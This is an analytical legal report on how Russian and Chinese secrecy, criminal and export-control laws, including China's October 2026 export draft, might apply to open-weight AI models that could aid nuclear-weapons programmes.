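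### What Russia lists as secret

Russia's 1993 state-secrets law protects information about the state's military, foreign-policy, economic and intelligence work if spreading it might harm Russian security. It explicitly covers information about the development, manufacture, storage and disposal of nuclear munitions, their components and the fissile material in them.

The president approves a more detailed list, which the government has to publish. Boris Yeltsin approved one in *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995), with separate items on nuclear munitions, on the design and operation of nuclear facilities, and on advances in nuclear science that could lead to a new level of weaponry. Ministries then draw up their own fuller lists, which they may keep secret. A Russian developer can therefore look up the general categories but not necessarily the details.

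The edict describes the whole list as information about state activities. A bomb design that an outsider works out from textbooks may reveal nothing about those activities, unless it happens to match a Russian design. The item on nuclear science is the most likely to cover private work, because it does not specify who has to make the advance.

Vladimir Putin extended the list in 2025 to foreign trade, economic policy and scientific developments, among other subjects, according to *Kremlin Finally Classifies Data On Russian Economy*, which cites Bloomberg and appeared on the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97. The rule for civilian nuclear information is more liberal. Russia's law on atomic energy, in a translation on Argonne National Laboratory's website, makes such information accessible unless it contains a state secret, but the law does not cover weapons work.

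### Russians who work something out for themselves

Information that a Russian citizen or company produces alone becomes secret only if officials classify it, which Article 10 of the state-secrets law allows if the information falls within the list of state secrets. Either the owner or a government agency can propose classification. The owner then signs an agreement not to spread the information, and the state pays compensation for any loss. An owner who refuses to sign gets a warning about the penalties for spreading it, and can challenge the classification in court.

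This goes further than French law, under which officials probably could not bind a company that had never worked for them. But it works only if an official learns about the information in time. Article 10 also doesn't let officials restrict information that belongs to foreigners who obtained it lawfully, so they could not use the article against the owner of a Chinese or American model.

The law could probably cover an AI model's weights, because its definition of a carrier of secrets includes any material object in which the secret is expressed in "symbols, images, signals, technical solutions and processes". Weights that store a memorised classified document seem to fit this definition, but weights that only enable a model to work out the same information when prompted fit less well, for reasons that emerge from Zhang and Henderson's work on American law.

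The question is practical in Russia because Sber, a majority state-owned bank, has published the weights of some of its GigaChat models. If officials found listed nuclear information in such a model before its release, they could classify it and owe Sber compensation. Classifying it after release would achieve little because copies would already be abroad.

Russia's criminal code punishes people who disclose state secrets they learned through their work, studies or official duties. The maximum sentence is normally four years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious. Obtaining secrets unlawfully can bring up to eight years. A citizen who passes secrets to a foreign state or organisation, or otherwise helps it against Russia's security, commits treason. Since 2023, treason has carried a sentence of 12 years to life.

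Courts have applied the treason law to people who said they had used only public information. Igor Sutyagin, an arms-control researcher in Moscow, had no access to classified documents and said he had compiled his reports for a British company from newspapers and similar sources. Prosecutors called the company a front for American intelligence. A court sentenced him to 15 years in 2004, and Russia released him in a spy exchange in 2010. Several physicists from a Novosibirsk institute who had worked on hypersonic flight later faced treason charges. Their colleagues wrote in 2023 that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets and found none.

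A Russian who combines public facts about weapons takes a much greater risk than the wording of the secrecy law suggests. Sutyagin and the physicists had dealings with particular foreigners, while an AI developer that posts a model for anyone to download does not. But few Russian developers would want to rely on that difference after their own testers had reported a dangerous capability.

All these rules protect Russia's security, which is not the same as preventing proliferation. A model could help Pakistan improve its warheads without revealing any Russian secret or making Russia less safe. Russia's 1999 export control law is closer to Article I. It forbids Russians to take part in foreign trade in goods, information or services if they reliably know that a foreign state or person will use them to make weapons of mass destruction. This strict knowledge test would cover a consultant who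 knowingly advised a bomb programme, but probably not a company that published a general model, since the company would not know for certain that the model would be used this way and may not be trading with anyone.

### How China classifies information

China passed its Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the latest version keeps the original definition. The text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that is restricted to a limited group of people for a limited time. An engineer's private discovery does not meet this definition because officials have not designated it.

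Chinese officials can classify information on subjects including defence and science. Secrecy normally lasts for up to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on which of three levels applies. The secrecy administration and other central agencies decide in detail what belongs at each level, and the Central Military Commission does so for military matters. They have to announce these decisions within the relevant circles but don't have to publish them. Russia publishes its general list, but a Chinese start-up that trains a model on physics papers may be unable to find out which nuclear subjects are secret.

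Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to secrets. One change relevant to AI is that agencies must now take special care of data that become a state secret once gathered and linked. The judge in the Progressive case reasoned similarly about public sources. However, the Chinese rule applies to agencies' own data and does not make a private developer's conclusions secret.

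Chinese criminal law depends less on official classification than the definition of a state secret implies. It is a crime to supply state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners. The sentence is normally five to ten years in prison, but courts can impose the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court explained that intelligence includes unpublished matters that bear on national security, and that a person can be guilty of supplying an unmarked document if they knew or should have known of its importance. But the court treated posting state secrets on the open internet as a lesser crime, and did not extend that crime to intelligence. A developer that emailed a model's account of weapon physics to a foreign laboratory might therefore face more legal risk than one that published the whole model.

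### China's rules on what models may know and say

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They forbid content that endangers national security and require training data to come from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt developers that offer no such service. Moonshot's Chinese chatbot has to comply, but the measures don't control what Moonshot publishes for foreigners to download.

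In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to meet these requirements. The committee told developers to sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. The 31 risks it listed mostly concern political content, discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. It also advised developers to watch for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, without mentioning nuclear ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. It is voluntary, but regulators have used such standards when deciding whether to let a service launch.

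The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that the same committee and other official bodies issued in September 2025, warns that training data contain basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It says that models able to search for further information could give extremists and terrorists the ability to design and make such weapons. It recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It also warns that criminals can use open-source models to build malicious ones.

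Although the framework's warning concerns terrorists rather than the states covered by the assistance clause, it limits what China can claim not to have known. China's internet regulator guided the work on the framework, so Chinese officials can hardly say they were never told that a general model might carry weapons knowledge. But knowing of this general danger is very different from knowing that Kimi K3.1 Pro, or any other particular model, would help a particular programme.

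### The export draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), says 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. It gave the public until 15 November to comment.

*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business news service Caixin (财新网), says that the draft restricts exports of models with more than two trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds that threshold, with 2.8 trillion. Other criteria apply regardless of size. According to *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, China would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data", its most sensitive category, and restrict exports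 of those trained on "important data". It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence or core government work.

A ministry spokesperson explained how the draft treats different ways of going abroad, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

- Installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export and needs a licence, which is automatic if the computers belong to the company's own overseas cloud and the risk is fairly controllable.
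- Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface is not an export of the model. Nor is running a lightweight version on a user's device.
- Publishing a model openly is an export, but the developer gets an automatic licence and can in most cases go ahead as soon as it has reported the release.
- Technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers is outside the controls.

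The American order on Claude Fable and Mythos treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. China's draft does not, and its other priorities are odd for nuclear proliferation. It applies the strictest review to a company that installs a model for one foreign customer, even though officials can check that customer's name and purpose. It automatically licenses the publication of a model, which any weapons programme in the world could then use.

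The draft improves on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which, read literally, let a developer escape control by publishing. The Chinese exemption covers only technology already in the public domain, so a first publication still needs a licence, even if officials grant it at once.

The proposed ban on models trained on core data would presumably cover one trained on Chinese warhead documents, but not one that became good at weapons physics by learning ordinary science. If that second model had fewer than two trillion parameters and met no other criterion, its developer would not need a licence. Parameter count is a poor guide to nuclear danger, since a small model with the right training can outperform a much larger one on a particular subject.

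The ministry said it worried that malicious software might reach non-state actors and harm national security. Neither its notice nor its spokesperson mentioned nuclear weapons. The draft does ban exports of technology for work on disease-causing microbes, because the ministry considers this a matter of biological security.

### Whether Beijing could stop a release

Only a duty to register took effect on 16 October, although some headlines, such as *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), suggested that the new controls were already in force. Until the final list replaces the draft, companies have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They have to report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. A company that releases a model worldwide can't give a good answer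 to any of these questions.

The state-affiliated account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and had then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews, calls this an approval, but the notice only requires a company to submit information. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, while the duty to register was in force. If it registered too, the Chinese government knew about the release in advance, but may not have known what the model could do for a weapons programme.

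The government also has an older power that suits nuclear weapons better. Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted technology if it knows, should know, or has been notified by officials that there is a risk of someone using the technology to make weapons of mass destruction. Officials could notify a developer that its model posed this risk, without identifying a buyer who intends to build a bomb, and then refuse the licence. The developer might argue, though, that publishing a model for free is not exporting it.

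The rules differ in their legal force and in whether they reach a file that foreigners can download:

| Chinese rule or guidance | Binding? | Mentions nuclear or mass-destruction weapons? | Reaches weights published for foreign users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Training-data standards, 2024 and 2025 | No, but regulators use them | The 2024 document mentions only biological and chemical ones | No |
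| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, as advice |
| Export Control Law, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the developer should know of the risk or officials notify it |
| Export draft, October 2026 | Only the duty to register | Not in the ministry's explanation | Yes, for listed models |

Beijing can also act without using any of these rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A Chinese company that received such a request would have little hope of resisting it in court. Unlike the United States, China could not plausibly claim that its constitution prevented it from blocking a publication.

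China is probably not responsible for every model that its companies release. Being able to stop a release is different from making it, and Article I probably contains no general duty to prevent private help. China's power to stop a release matters mainly once its officials know that the release would help a weapons programme, because allowing it would then look like a choice.

An automatic licence complicates this, because granting it would be the state's own act. China could reply that nobody had examined the model, so the licence does not prove knowledge. That reply is reasonable for most models but weaker for one that leads the field in physics and engineering, because official guidance has warned about this kind of technical knowledge since 2025 and the government designed a licence that requires no information about it. If deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, approving every open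 release as soon as a company reports it would be a weak defence.

Another government could also make sure that Beijing knew of a model's dangers. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. If American weapons scientists found that a Chinese model gave serious help with building a nuclear weapon, Washington could tell Beijing before the weights were released. China might suspect a trick to hold back a competitor, but it could not later say that it had no reason to check the model. The warning might itself reveal secrets, as the lawsuit against The Progressive did.

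### What the two governments say about proliferation

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) during the review conference that spring. In it, China said that nuclear-weapon states should not give non-nuclear-weapon states weapons-grade material, or technology and equipment for military use. China also called on countries that take part in nuclear sharing to stop exchanging nuclear information. It evidently accepts that knowledge as well as hardware can contribute to proliferation.

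These demands are about other governments. The one on technology directly follows a complaint about AUKUS, under which the United States and Britain are to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The paper does not mention AI or private companies. China's domestic law requires more of developers in this area than its diplomats ask of other states, since an exporter in China can need a licence because of a risk it should have known about, even if it did not.

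The paper is much less supportive of controls on peaceful uses. It opposes countries that "overstretch the concept of national security" and use export controls to cut supply chains, and it rejects inappropriate restrictions on poorer countries. Six months later the commerce ministry cited national security when it proposed export controls on AI. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because the draft leaves most access open and promises further help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. China offers AI to developing countries as a benefit, much as Article IV offers them nuclear science, so it has a strong reason not to treat open models as a proliferation risk.

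Russia's position has changed more over time. A capable model published by Sber would be a serious problem for Moscow under the ban on sharing information that the Soviet Union proposed in 1965. At later review conferences, Russia's complaints about Article I concerned American weapons in Europe. The tests in Russian law are now whether a disclosure harms Russia and whether an exporter reliably knows of a foreign weapons programme. A Russian developer could pass both with a release that the Soviet draft would have prohibited.
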